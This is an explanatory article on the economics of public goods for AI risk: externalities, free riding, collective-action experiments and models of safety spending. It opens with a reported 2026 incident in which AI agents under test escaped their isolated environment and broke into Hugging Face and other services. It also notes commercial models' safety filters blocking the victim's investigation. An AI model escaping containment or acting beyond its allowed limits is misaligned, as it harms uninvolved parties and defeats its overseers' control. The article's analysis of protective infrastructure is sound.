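# Public goods for managing risks from advanced AI: what protective infrastructure is needed and who pays for it

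## What is meant by external harm, public goods and resilience

Advanced AI systems can harm people who neither build nor use them, and many of the measures that would limit this harm protect everyone, regardless of who pays for them. Examples include a fix for a flaw in widely used software and a network that detects new pathogens early. Economists call such things public goods, and have long argued that markets supply too few of them. Both AI policy and economics address which of these goods a society with advanced AI needs and who should pay for them, and the terms used here come from both fields.

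### A cost that fell on an outsider

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing two of its AI models in a computing environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. Agents (AI programs that take actions by themselves rather than only answering questions) running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download and had no part in the test.

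According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company cleaned up by rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and having its teams respond around the clock. Some of the work also fell on users, whom the company advised to replace their own access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The disclosure does not estimate the total cost.

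Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time working out what its agents had done. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its research budget rather than spending extra. This is a private cost, meaning one that falls on the party whose activity caused it. OpenAI also had private reasons to bear it, because it faced possible legal trouble and a coming stock-market listing whose price depends on whether investors trust the company. Neither reason gives a developer an incentive to account for the hours that another organization's staff lost.

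Those lost hours are a negative externality: a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and receive no compensation. Unlike a customer who buys a faulty product, Hugging Face never chose to deal with the party that caused the harm. If the party that causes a harm pays for it in full, the harm remains but the externality is gone. Economists say that such a party has internalised the cost, meaning that it now takes the cost into account in its decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that developers of general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task) internalise only some of the potential cost of its risks. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* brings together the research for governments, with the help of over 100 experts.

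It is unclear whether OpenAI will internalise this cost. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked it to publish the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power. When The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither, and Hugging Face had not sued. Delangue's demand was closer to a request for public goods than for damages, since it would have made good little of Hugging Face's own loss. He wanted the computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences, and the records so that any researcher could study them.

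On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its poor oversight of its testing had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The suit seeks to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Civil penalties go to public funds, so they would make OpenAI pay for the conduct without compensating Hugging Face. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta speaks of 80 known incidents, which at one violation each would come to only $200,000.

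OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Some security researchers instead blame human error, saying that OpenAI failed to configure a test environment properly. That would make the incident one company's mistake, for which The Next Web concludes OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. The incident meets the definition of external harm under either explanation, because the harm fell on Hugging Face. The explanation does affect how many more such incidents to expect, and the view that this was a one-off looks weak. Forlini notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, searched its own records after the break-in and found three unrelated cases of the same kind. By 28 July, OpenAI had also found that its agents had breached four more outside services in the same incident.

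Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with AI engineers on staff and its own hardware. A hospital or small bank in the same position would have had much less to respond with.

### Four kinds of good

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by two properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep people from using it. Combining these properties gives four kinds of good, which they illustrate with examples from outside AI: an oil reserve is a private good, a satellite network is a club good, ocean fish are a common-pool good (they write "common good"), and a stable climate is a public good. There are examples of all four in AI as well.

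| | The provider can shut people out | The provider cannot shut people out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use by one leaves less for others | Private good: an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Common-pool good: the hours that volunteer maintainers have for reading reports of software flaws |
| Use by one leaves no less for others | Club good: an AI security tool that a company offers only to approved customers | Public good: a published fix for a flaw in free, widely used software |

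In the common-pool example, maintainers are the people, often unpaid, who review and accept changes to an open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anyone can send them a report, and each report uses up some of the same few hours.

"Public" in this scheme describes who can benefit from a good, not who produces it or pays for it, so a private company that publishes a software fix has produced a public good. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a good can be public within a community, a city, a country or a region, but they concentrate on the global level because they expect AI's effects to be global. A backup pump that protects one town is a local public good, while a warning about a new virus is a global one because it is useful everywhere.

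Real cases fit the four boxes less neatly than the table suggests, mostly because whether a good is excludable is often somebody's decision. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first sent its evidence to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The commercial models were club goods, and Hugging Face was excluded for reasons unrelated to payment. GLM-5.2's parameters were a public good, but the machines needed to run them were not, and a smaller organisation might have lacked them.

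There is sometimes a good reason to restrict access to protective tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that a tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Blomquist and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem. Some safety measures advance AI capabilities or depend on them, so sharing safety work freely can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous abilities. Some protective infrastructure will therefore probably be restricted deliberately. One example is a programme that OpenAI announced in September 2026, which offers subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and support to water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Access to the tools is a club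 good, but it can help provide a local public good. If the tools keep a water utility running through an attack, everyone in town still has water, whether or not they have access to the tools.

### Free riding, and two views of who should pay

Free riding means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it, which is possible when the good is non-excludable. A bank that uses software that is free to use receives its security fixes whether or not it funds the maintainers, so it may leave the funding to others without any bad intent. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety, where countries, companies and research institutions may each invest too little because they know they will benefit from what the others do. A developer that takes a safety measure also pays for it out of its own profits, while most of the benefit goes to others.

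The same paper describes safe AI development as protection against AI's negative externalities and suggests that this protection may itself be a global public good. The two concepts therefore overlap considerably, but they lead to different views of who should pay. People who start from the externality will want the developer to pay because it caused the cost, while those who start from the public good will look first to shared funding, usually taxes, because everyone benefits. Blomquist and colleagues see a danger in starting from the public good and insist that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and the states behind them.

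These definitions don't determine who should pay. Repaired shared software is a public good whether taxpayers, a charity or AI companies paid for the repair, and many of the flaws existed long before AI made them easier to find. The report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations and leaves open how much of the burden governments should carry.

### Resilience, as distinct from prevention

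Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms that come with general-purpose AI. The four verbs follow the course of a shock, such as a cyberattack. Beforehand, an organisation can resist by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by looking for its own weak points. During the attack, it absorbs the damage by cutting off the infected part of its network while backup systems keep its most important functions running. It recovers by restoring its data from copies stored offline, which also spares it from paying a ransom. Afterwards, it helps others adapt by reporting the incident to a body that can learn from it. One measure can serve more than one of these purposes.

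Prevention acts on the AI model. A developer can train it to behave as intended, refuse to release it, or restrict who may use it and for what. Resilience measures leave the model as it is and change the world it acts on. The technical measures among these are defensive technologies, defined in the report's glossary as technologies that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it.

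*Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba's essay for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, illustrates resilience with the examples of fire and electricity. Fire fits the distinction between resilience and prevention well, because hydrants, fire departments and fire-resistant building materials made cities able to cope with fire without changing fire itself. Electricity fits it less well, because insulated wires and circuit breakers are changes to the electrical system, which makes them closer to prevention in the sense used here.

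The reason to have both is what engineers call defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards inside a single model may miss harms that arise from how AI systems interact with people, institutions and other AI systems. Weaknesses in one part of society can also undo strengths in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

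The two ideas overlap, and independent testing belongs to both. Bengio and colleagues count audits by outside experts as a way of resisting shocks, but an audit also examines the model and may well lead the developer to change it.

### What the proposals include

Taken together, proposals for protective infrastructure cover the following:

- Secure shared software: finding and repairing flaws in code that many organisations have in common.
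- Pathogen detection and defence: early-warning networks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, medical stockpiles, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- Independent testing: institutions outside the developers that examine models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.
- Verification of how computing power is used: means of checking what the owners of large numbers of AI chips run on them.
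- Identification of AI agents: means of tracing an agent that acts online to the person or company responsible for it.
- Incident response: people and agreed procedures for containing a failure and warning those whom it affects.
- Fallback for essential services: backups and manual procedures that keep water, power and payments going when the normal systems fail.

These protections are public goods to differing degrees. A published software fix is close to a pure public good. An independent tester's findings are a public good if the tester publishes them, but a much narrower good if only the developer can read them. A utility's backup equipment mainly serves the utility's customers.

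The July break-in shows why agent identification is on the list. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model had driven the attack, and OpenAI acknowledged its responsibility only on 21 July. A way to trace the agents might have avoided that delay. However, it would have had to work on agents that were already acting outside their limits, which is much harder than labelling agents that stay within them.

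People disagree about how far the list should extend. Zaremba explains that the OpenAI Foundation has chosen four areas for its first work on resilience: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The work on model safety includes research on making models do what people intend, which is prevention under the distinction above. The work on young people will begin with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human connection. Such research is a public good when published, but many of the young people use the products themselves, so the harm is not external in the way that Hugging Face's was.

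Jobs are another point of difference. The foundation considers AI's economic effects part of the broader resilience agenda but runs that work as a separate programme because of the scale of the change it expects. Bengio and colleagues treat labour markets within the same framework as everything else, with unemployment insurance to absorb the shock and retraining to recover from it. Their framework also includes media literacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

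A wide definition of resilience has some merit, because losing many jobs quickly strains a society even if its computer systems are unharmed. But it makes spending figures hard to compare. A grant for research on teenagers and chatbots does not help protect a water utility, and the foundation's $25 billion pledge covers curing diseases as well as resilience.

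## Why too little protection gets built

Protection against harm from AI can fall short either because developers do not bear all the harm they cause or because those who build defences cannot charge everyone who benefits. The July break-in involved both problems. Hugging Face bore costs that OpenAI had caused, then published an account of the attack that other companies could learn from for free.

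Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. If courts made every developer pay in full for the damage its models do, developers would test more carefully, but a volunteer who repairs a ten-year-old flaw in a shared library would still earn nothing from the companies that use it. Even full payment is an optimistic assumption, because some developers own too little to pay. If taxpayers instead funded every such repair, the library would be safer, but developers would have no more reason to be careful than before. They might have less, since they would be liable for less damage.

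### Samuelson's condition

With a private good, such as an hour of chip time, each buyer keeps buying until another hour is worth no more to that buyer than it costs. A public good needs a different rule because one unit serves everyone at once. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied it in 1954: spend until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost, where "marginal" means "from one more unit". With G for the amount of the good, MB for each person's marginal benefit and MC for the marginal cost:

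MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing the size of a shared flat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra square metre costs $100 a year and is worth $60 to Cecil and $50 to Dorothy. Neither would pay for it alone, but they should take it together because its combined value to them is $110.

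The gap widens with more people, as another invented example shows. Suppose twenty firms rely on one software library. If the group spends a total of G million dollars on securing it, each firm avoids losses of 2 ln(1+G) million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further million prevents less loss than the one before, as happens when people fix the worst flaws first.

A firm that considers only its own losses keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar. Its marginal benefit is 2/(1+G), which equals 1 when G is 1, so once total spending reaches $1 million, no firm gains by adding more. The marginal benefit to the group is twenty times as large, 40/(1+G), and doesn't fall to 1 until G is 39.

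| | Firms acting alone | Best for the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | $1 million | $39 million |
| Losses avoided by all twenty firms | $27.7 million | $147.6 million |
| Net gain | $26.7 million | $108.6 million |

If the firms agreed to split the $39 million equally, each would pay $1.95 million and end up about $4.1 million better off, on average, than if they all acted alone. But a firm that broke the agreement would save its $1.95 million and lose only about $100,000 worth of protection, because the other nineteen would still spend $37 million.

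Using Samuelson's condition also requires information that firms have reason to hide. If the group charges each firm according to how much it says it benefits, a firm does best to say that it hardly benefits from the library. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's own remark that selfish people will "give false signals" about how much they want a public good.

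Taxes prevent free riding because nobody can opt out, but they can distort behaviour, such as by discouraging work. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the rule only for taxes without this effect. Suppose raising $1 million in tax cost the economy $1.3 million. The best total in the library example would then fall from $39 million to about $30 million, which is still thirty times what the firms would spend on their own.

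### Why large groups do worse

The firms in the example would spend $1 million in total whether there were two of them or two hundred, but the best total rises with every firm that joins. If each firm acts alone, two firms would get 70% of the possible net gain, and twenty would get only 25%.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing the amount of a public good that would be best for it. Each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the total benefit, so it is less likely that any one member would gain enough to pay for the good. Large groups also cost more to organise, and one member's failure to contribute is harder to notice. Olson's solution was "selective incentives", which are rewards that only contributors get or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. For a software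 library, one such reward could be a support contract for paying members.

Olson's prediction is about the shortfall. The absolute amount doesn't shrink with group size in the library example. How evenly the benefits are spread also matters. Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough to provide the good even when it has to pay for all of it. If one of the twenty firms received half of the total benefit and the other nineteen shared the rest, the big firm would spend $19 million on its own and the others would pay nothing. The group's net gain would be $100.8 million, not far below the maximum.

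Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards because they serve its own interests, and the rest of the world would benefit too. They add that great powers acting separately may spur each other to race, which would undo some of that benefit.

### What people do in experiments

The theory so far assumes that everyone cares only about their own payoff, but in experiments many people don't. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In every round each student received 20 tokens, worth real money, and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 32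 tokens, but someone who gave nothing while the other three gave everything finished with 44.

In 12 earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter summarise, average contributions began at 40% to 60% of what people had, whereas purely selfish players would have given nothing. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) explain the decline by a common preference for giving when others give, but somewhat less than they do. Contributions in a group of such people will fall even if few of them set out to exploit the others.

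Fehr and Gächter ran ten rounds of the plain game and ten in which players could see what the others had given and pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10% of the other player's earnings for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment: all rounds | No punishment: last round | Punishment: all rounds | Punishment: last round |
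| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New groups in every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups with punishment, 82.5% of the students gave all 20 tokens in the last round. Players punished low contributors even when they would almost certainly never meet them again and punishing brought the punisher no material benefit.

The effect is fragile. Nikiforakis repeated the experiment but let players strike back at those who had punished them. Contributions then fell about as fast as they do without punishment. AI companies and governments can usually strike back, so this version is probably closer to their situation. The students also knew exactly what a contribution was worth, whereas nobody knows what another million dollars for a pathogen early-warning network would achieve. And a company's managers answer to shareholders, who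 may not share the students' concern for fairness. So the experiments give some reason to expect voluntary funding at first, but not much reason to expect it to continue unless contributions are visible and non-payers face a penalty they cannot easily retaliate against.

### Preparedness for AI emergencies

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses the same reasoning to explain why AI developers' safety policies contain little about how developers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. The policies concentrate on prevention, setting out which dangerous abilities would make a developer add safeguards or hold back a model.

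Mengesha argues that too little protection gets built because preparedness benefits everyone a crisis would otherwise hurt, while its costs fall on the few organisations that must slow development, release a model more narrowly or keep people and equipment on standby. Those organisations earn their returns from speed and market share. Olson's argument suggests that they will also have a political advantage, since a handful of companies with much to lose can organise far more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little.

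Some obstacles have less to do with free riding. A company that writes down in advance what it will do, and when, gives up room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If it sets the alarm threshold too low, false alarms destroy the system's credibility, and if too high, harm builds up unseen. Monitoring also needs funding every year. Without it, Mengesha argues, continuous monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning, which makes the next round of funding harder to justify.

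Mengesha argues from incentives and does not measure the shortfall. Some of the benefits are less diffuse than Mengesha implies, because a cloud provider that can quickly shut down a rogue agent protects its own customers as well as strangers. Mengesha does not want to take money from prevention, and still ranks it first where human extinction is at stake. The proposed remedy, a public registry of response plans, is meant to be cheap. Mengesha relies on a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones for the broader claim that societies spend too little on AI safety.

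### How much spending is warranted

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers one extreme harm, the extinction of humanity. In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Everyone makes the same choice, so the answer is what people would want if all of them paid, with free riding left out. At the end of a period of some years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The best amount to spend is the point at which the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that it buys. Jones rearranges this into

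s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so V is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the product is 0.018. He reads this as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

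For the full model he needs to say how the risk responds to money, and assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each person spends, and α sets how quickly spending shrinks the removable part. In his baseline, Jones sets α by assuming that spending a full year's world GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He finds that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and he goes on to change one input at a time.

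| Input | Baseline | Best annual spending if the input changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% at 20%; 20.8% at 80% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% at 20%; 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
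| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% at 5 years; 10.2% at 20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | 29.5% if they count as much as one more population of today's size |

When spending is very effective, the best amount falls below the baseline because less money is needed. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of U.S. GDP at more than $310 billion a year. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average best amount rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs in which it was zero fell to 13%.

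Every answer in the table is above 5%, but the table changes only one input at a time, which makes the result look more robust than it is. If money can remove only 20% of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of that removable part, Jones's equation gives zero at his baseline risk of 1%.

The baseline also fails a direct check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of its cost. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model's period is ten years, with spending throughout, but the draft enters the value of life as 180 single years of consumption instead of 18 ten-year periods. Correcting this lowers the quick estimate from 1.8%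 of GDP a year to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States. The full model then gives zero spending until the risk passes about 2.4%, and its earlier answers of 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP correspond to risks of 5% and 10%.

Estimates of that size are mainstream among AI researchers. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But his claim that even a 1% risk justifies enormous spending does not hold under his baseline assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk.

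A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500 in total. At $10 million a life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. How hard that is to achieve depends on the size of the initial risk.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Share of the risk that the money must remove to break even |
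| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

On Jones's baseline assumptions, the money would remove about 3% of the risk, which is enough only in the last row. Those assumptions do not come from data, and in his simulations the share of risk removed by spending a year's GDP varies from 0% to 99%. His smooth curve also understates the effect of the first few billion dollars if they go to unusually good projects. Other models also rely on guesses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, but describes such results as a scenario built from judgments about risk.

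Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk would be acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits. They calculate that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. They put current spending on AI safety at close to 0% of world GDP and call the underinvestment "colossal". The claim that this spending should rise is much easier to defend than any particular percentage.

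These figures concern extinction or comparable catastrophe, so none of them is a budget for the protective goods listed earlier. A patched software library or a water utility's backup pump mostly prevents smaller losses, and preventing those losses would have to justify its cost.

Jones also leaves open who would pay. He told Gilson that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be safer if they slowed down. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's case for investing much more but doubts that countries will do it. He uses defence against asteroids as a test. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation threatens every country, so most of the benefit of deflecting it goes to people outside the country that pays. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion to reduce the ten-year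 chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, compared with the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

The estimate depends on a guess that the programme halved the risk. Low spending also does not prove that people want so little protection. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The United States and Europe nevertheless pay for nearly all asteroid defence. Chevalier expects this free riding to be worse with AI, because AI development brings immediate profits. If the United States held back its own developers, countries that need the growth more might respond by taking greater risks.

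## How individual contributions add up to shared protection

One country can protect the whole world from an asteroid, because a single successful deflection is enough. But if nine of ten suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can still buy from the tenth. How separate efforts combine therefore affects who has a reason to contribute and what would get the others to contribute.

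In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases where protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort, or on the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this distinction to computer systems and illustrated it with a city under attack. The sum matters if a single wall protects the city and its strength depends on the builders' total work. The smallest effort matters if attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, and the largest matters if there are several walls and only the highest one counts. Economists also study a fourth case, in which there is no protection until contributions reach a certain total.

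In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n parties, and X is the protection that all of them get.

| Type | Formula | Incentive problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Each party counts only its own share of the benefit |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Everyone would rather that someone else did the work |
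| Threshold | X = B if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 (B is the full protection and T the total needed) | Nobody wants to pay if the total may fall short |

### Sums

The shared software library on which twenty firms spend too little is an example of protection that depends on the sum of contributions. In Varian's model of such cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. For example, a bank might gain 10 from a secure library and pay 2 per unit of effort, while a security firm gains 3 and pays 1. The bank's ratio is 5 and the security firm's is 3, so the bank does the work at twice the necessary cost. A common fund could hire the security firm instead.

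If the parties act one after another, total contributions can fall further. A party with a lot at stake may commit to giving nothing, which leaves the work to a party that cares less and will contribute less.

Varian also adds an attacker to the model. The outcome depends on how the defender's costs relative to its potential loss compare with the attacker's costs relative to its potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to spend up to its limit and the attacker keeps attacking. AI could shift this comparison in either direction, since it can make both attack and defence cheaper.

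### Weakest links

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original article, Hirshleifer (1985) describes how each of two parties matches the other's contribution, up to the level it would choose for itself, when only the smaller contribution counts. This leaves less room for free riding, because a party that cuts its effort below everyone else's loses protection too. Varian finds that any number of parties with identical costs and benefits can reach the level that is best for the group.

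DNA suppliers may fail to achieve shared protection. If one supplier expects another not to screen, its own screening will seem pointless, and the others may reason the same way. Suppliers also differ in how much they gain from screening relative to its costs, and the one with the least to gain sets the level of protection for all.

In an invented example, ten suppliers each gain 8 ln(1+x) million dollars, where x is the lowest screening level any of them chooses. Each unit of screening costs $1 million for nine of them and $4 million for the tenth, a small firm. The nine would each choose a level of 7, but the small firm stops at 1, so everyone gets the protection of level 1. The best level for the group is about 5.2. If the other nine each paid the small firm about $0.85 million to reach that level, it would be no worse off, and each of the nine would gain about $4 million after the payment.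 A minimum standard may therefore work better with help for firms that find it expensive to meet.

Larger groups are more fragile because each new member may be careless. If each supplier independently had a 95% chance of keeping up its screening, the chance that all of them did would be 60% with ten suppliers and 8% with fifty.

Varian's analysis of liability also supports minimum standards. Making one party pay for all the damage doesn't work when protection depends on the weakest link, because the party that receives compensation has no reason to be careful. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

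Real cases are often less extreme. Hirshleifer describes a range between the sum and the weakest link in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still help. If one of ten DNA suppliers doesn't screen orders and an attacker doesn't know which, picking one at random gives the attacker a 90% chance of being screened. The nine careful suppliers then provide real protection, at least until attackers learn which one doesn't screen.

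### Best shots

Free riding is worst when only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted this from theory and confirmed it in experiments. They found the least free riding in the weakest-link case, where the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets.

A fix for a flaw in shared software might cost 8 to write and be worth 5 to each of ten users. Its total value is 50, but a user who wrote it alone would lose 3, so nobody writes it. If the ten split the cost, each would pay 0.8 and gain 4.2 overall. However, each would gain more by refusing to pay while the other nine went ahead.

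If one user gains 12 instead of 5, that user writes the fix for its own benefit and the other nine free ride. This makes the ten a privileged group in Olson's sense, but it solves the problem only if everyone knows who will act. If two users each gain 12, each would write the fix if the other wouldn't, but would rather let the other do it and save the 8. Suppose they decide at the same time without talking, and both follow the same strategy. In equilibrium, each writes the fix with a probability of one third, which leaves a 44% chance that nobody does. With ten such users, that chance rises to 64%. Varian treats the best shot as equivalent to the sum, with the party that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing the work, so he leaves out the possibility that nobody acts because each user hopes another will.

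The obvious remedy is to pay one capable provider, since a second copy of the same fix adds nothing. Splitting the money can also leave every project too small. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this happening in Europe, where public computing grants supported separate AI models for different languages. The projects succeeded in their own languages, but none had enough computing power to build a frontier model. Funding several teams makes more sense when nobody knows which approach will work, as in much basic research.

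### Thresholds

An incident-response centre might cost $20 million a year to staff around the clock and be worth $5 million to each of ten companies. If nine companies have paid $2 million each, the tenth does best to pay its share as well, because otherwise there is no centre. Companies hold back for fear that the others won't pay. A pledge that binds each company only once the total reaches $20 million removes the risk of paying for a centre that the others don't fund.

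This works because the companies know the target. When the threshold is a danger point to avoid, people may not know where it lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters by having 400 students play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate change.

Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, fewer than 150 in the basic version, each member lost €15, which came out of a separate €20 fund that each student had been given. If everyone bought 15 chips, each student went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

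In the other versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
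| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

The value of one more chip explains the difference. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves every member €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. It is worth €2 to the ten members together, so the group should buy it, but no individual will. Not knowing the size of the loss made little difference because the average loss was still €15.

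In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how uncertain a threshold can be before people lose the incentive to cooperate. If the threshold lies in a range R chips wide, each chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if R is 15.8 or less. They report results for 500 students and five ranges.

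| Where the threshold lay | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they appear to come from the same groups. The new evidence is therefore in the middle three rows, and it fits the prediction well.

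A later experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), found a less complete collapse. In it, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 and could give up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold received a warning that narrowed the range.

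| What the groups knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
| --- | --- |
| The threshold was $120 | 9 of 10 |
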